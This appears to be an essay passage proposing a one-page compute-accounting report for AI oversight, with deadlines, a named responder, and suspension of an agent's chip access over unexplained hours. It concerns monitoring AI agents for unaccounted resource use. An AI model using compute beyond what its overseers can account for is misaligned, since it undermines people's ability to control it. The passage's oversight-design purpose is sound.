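Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages, and few people outside the field will finish it. Longer reports about compute could easily go unread too. The history of secret budgets suggests that even people who read such reports may do little about them. Truman's committee, for example, dropped its questions about Hanford after one telephone call.

A report on compute could fit on one page listing the hours available, the hours explained, the hours left unexplained and how long each unexplained item has been open. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on a developer's decisions, so the page also needs a deadline and a named person who must respond to it. For example, the company could suspend an agent's access to new chips if nobody had accounted for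 its unexplained hours within 30 days, which would give managers who need the agent a reason to read the page.
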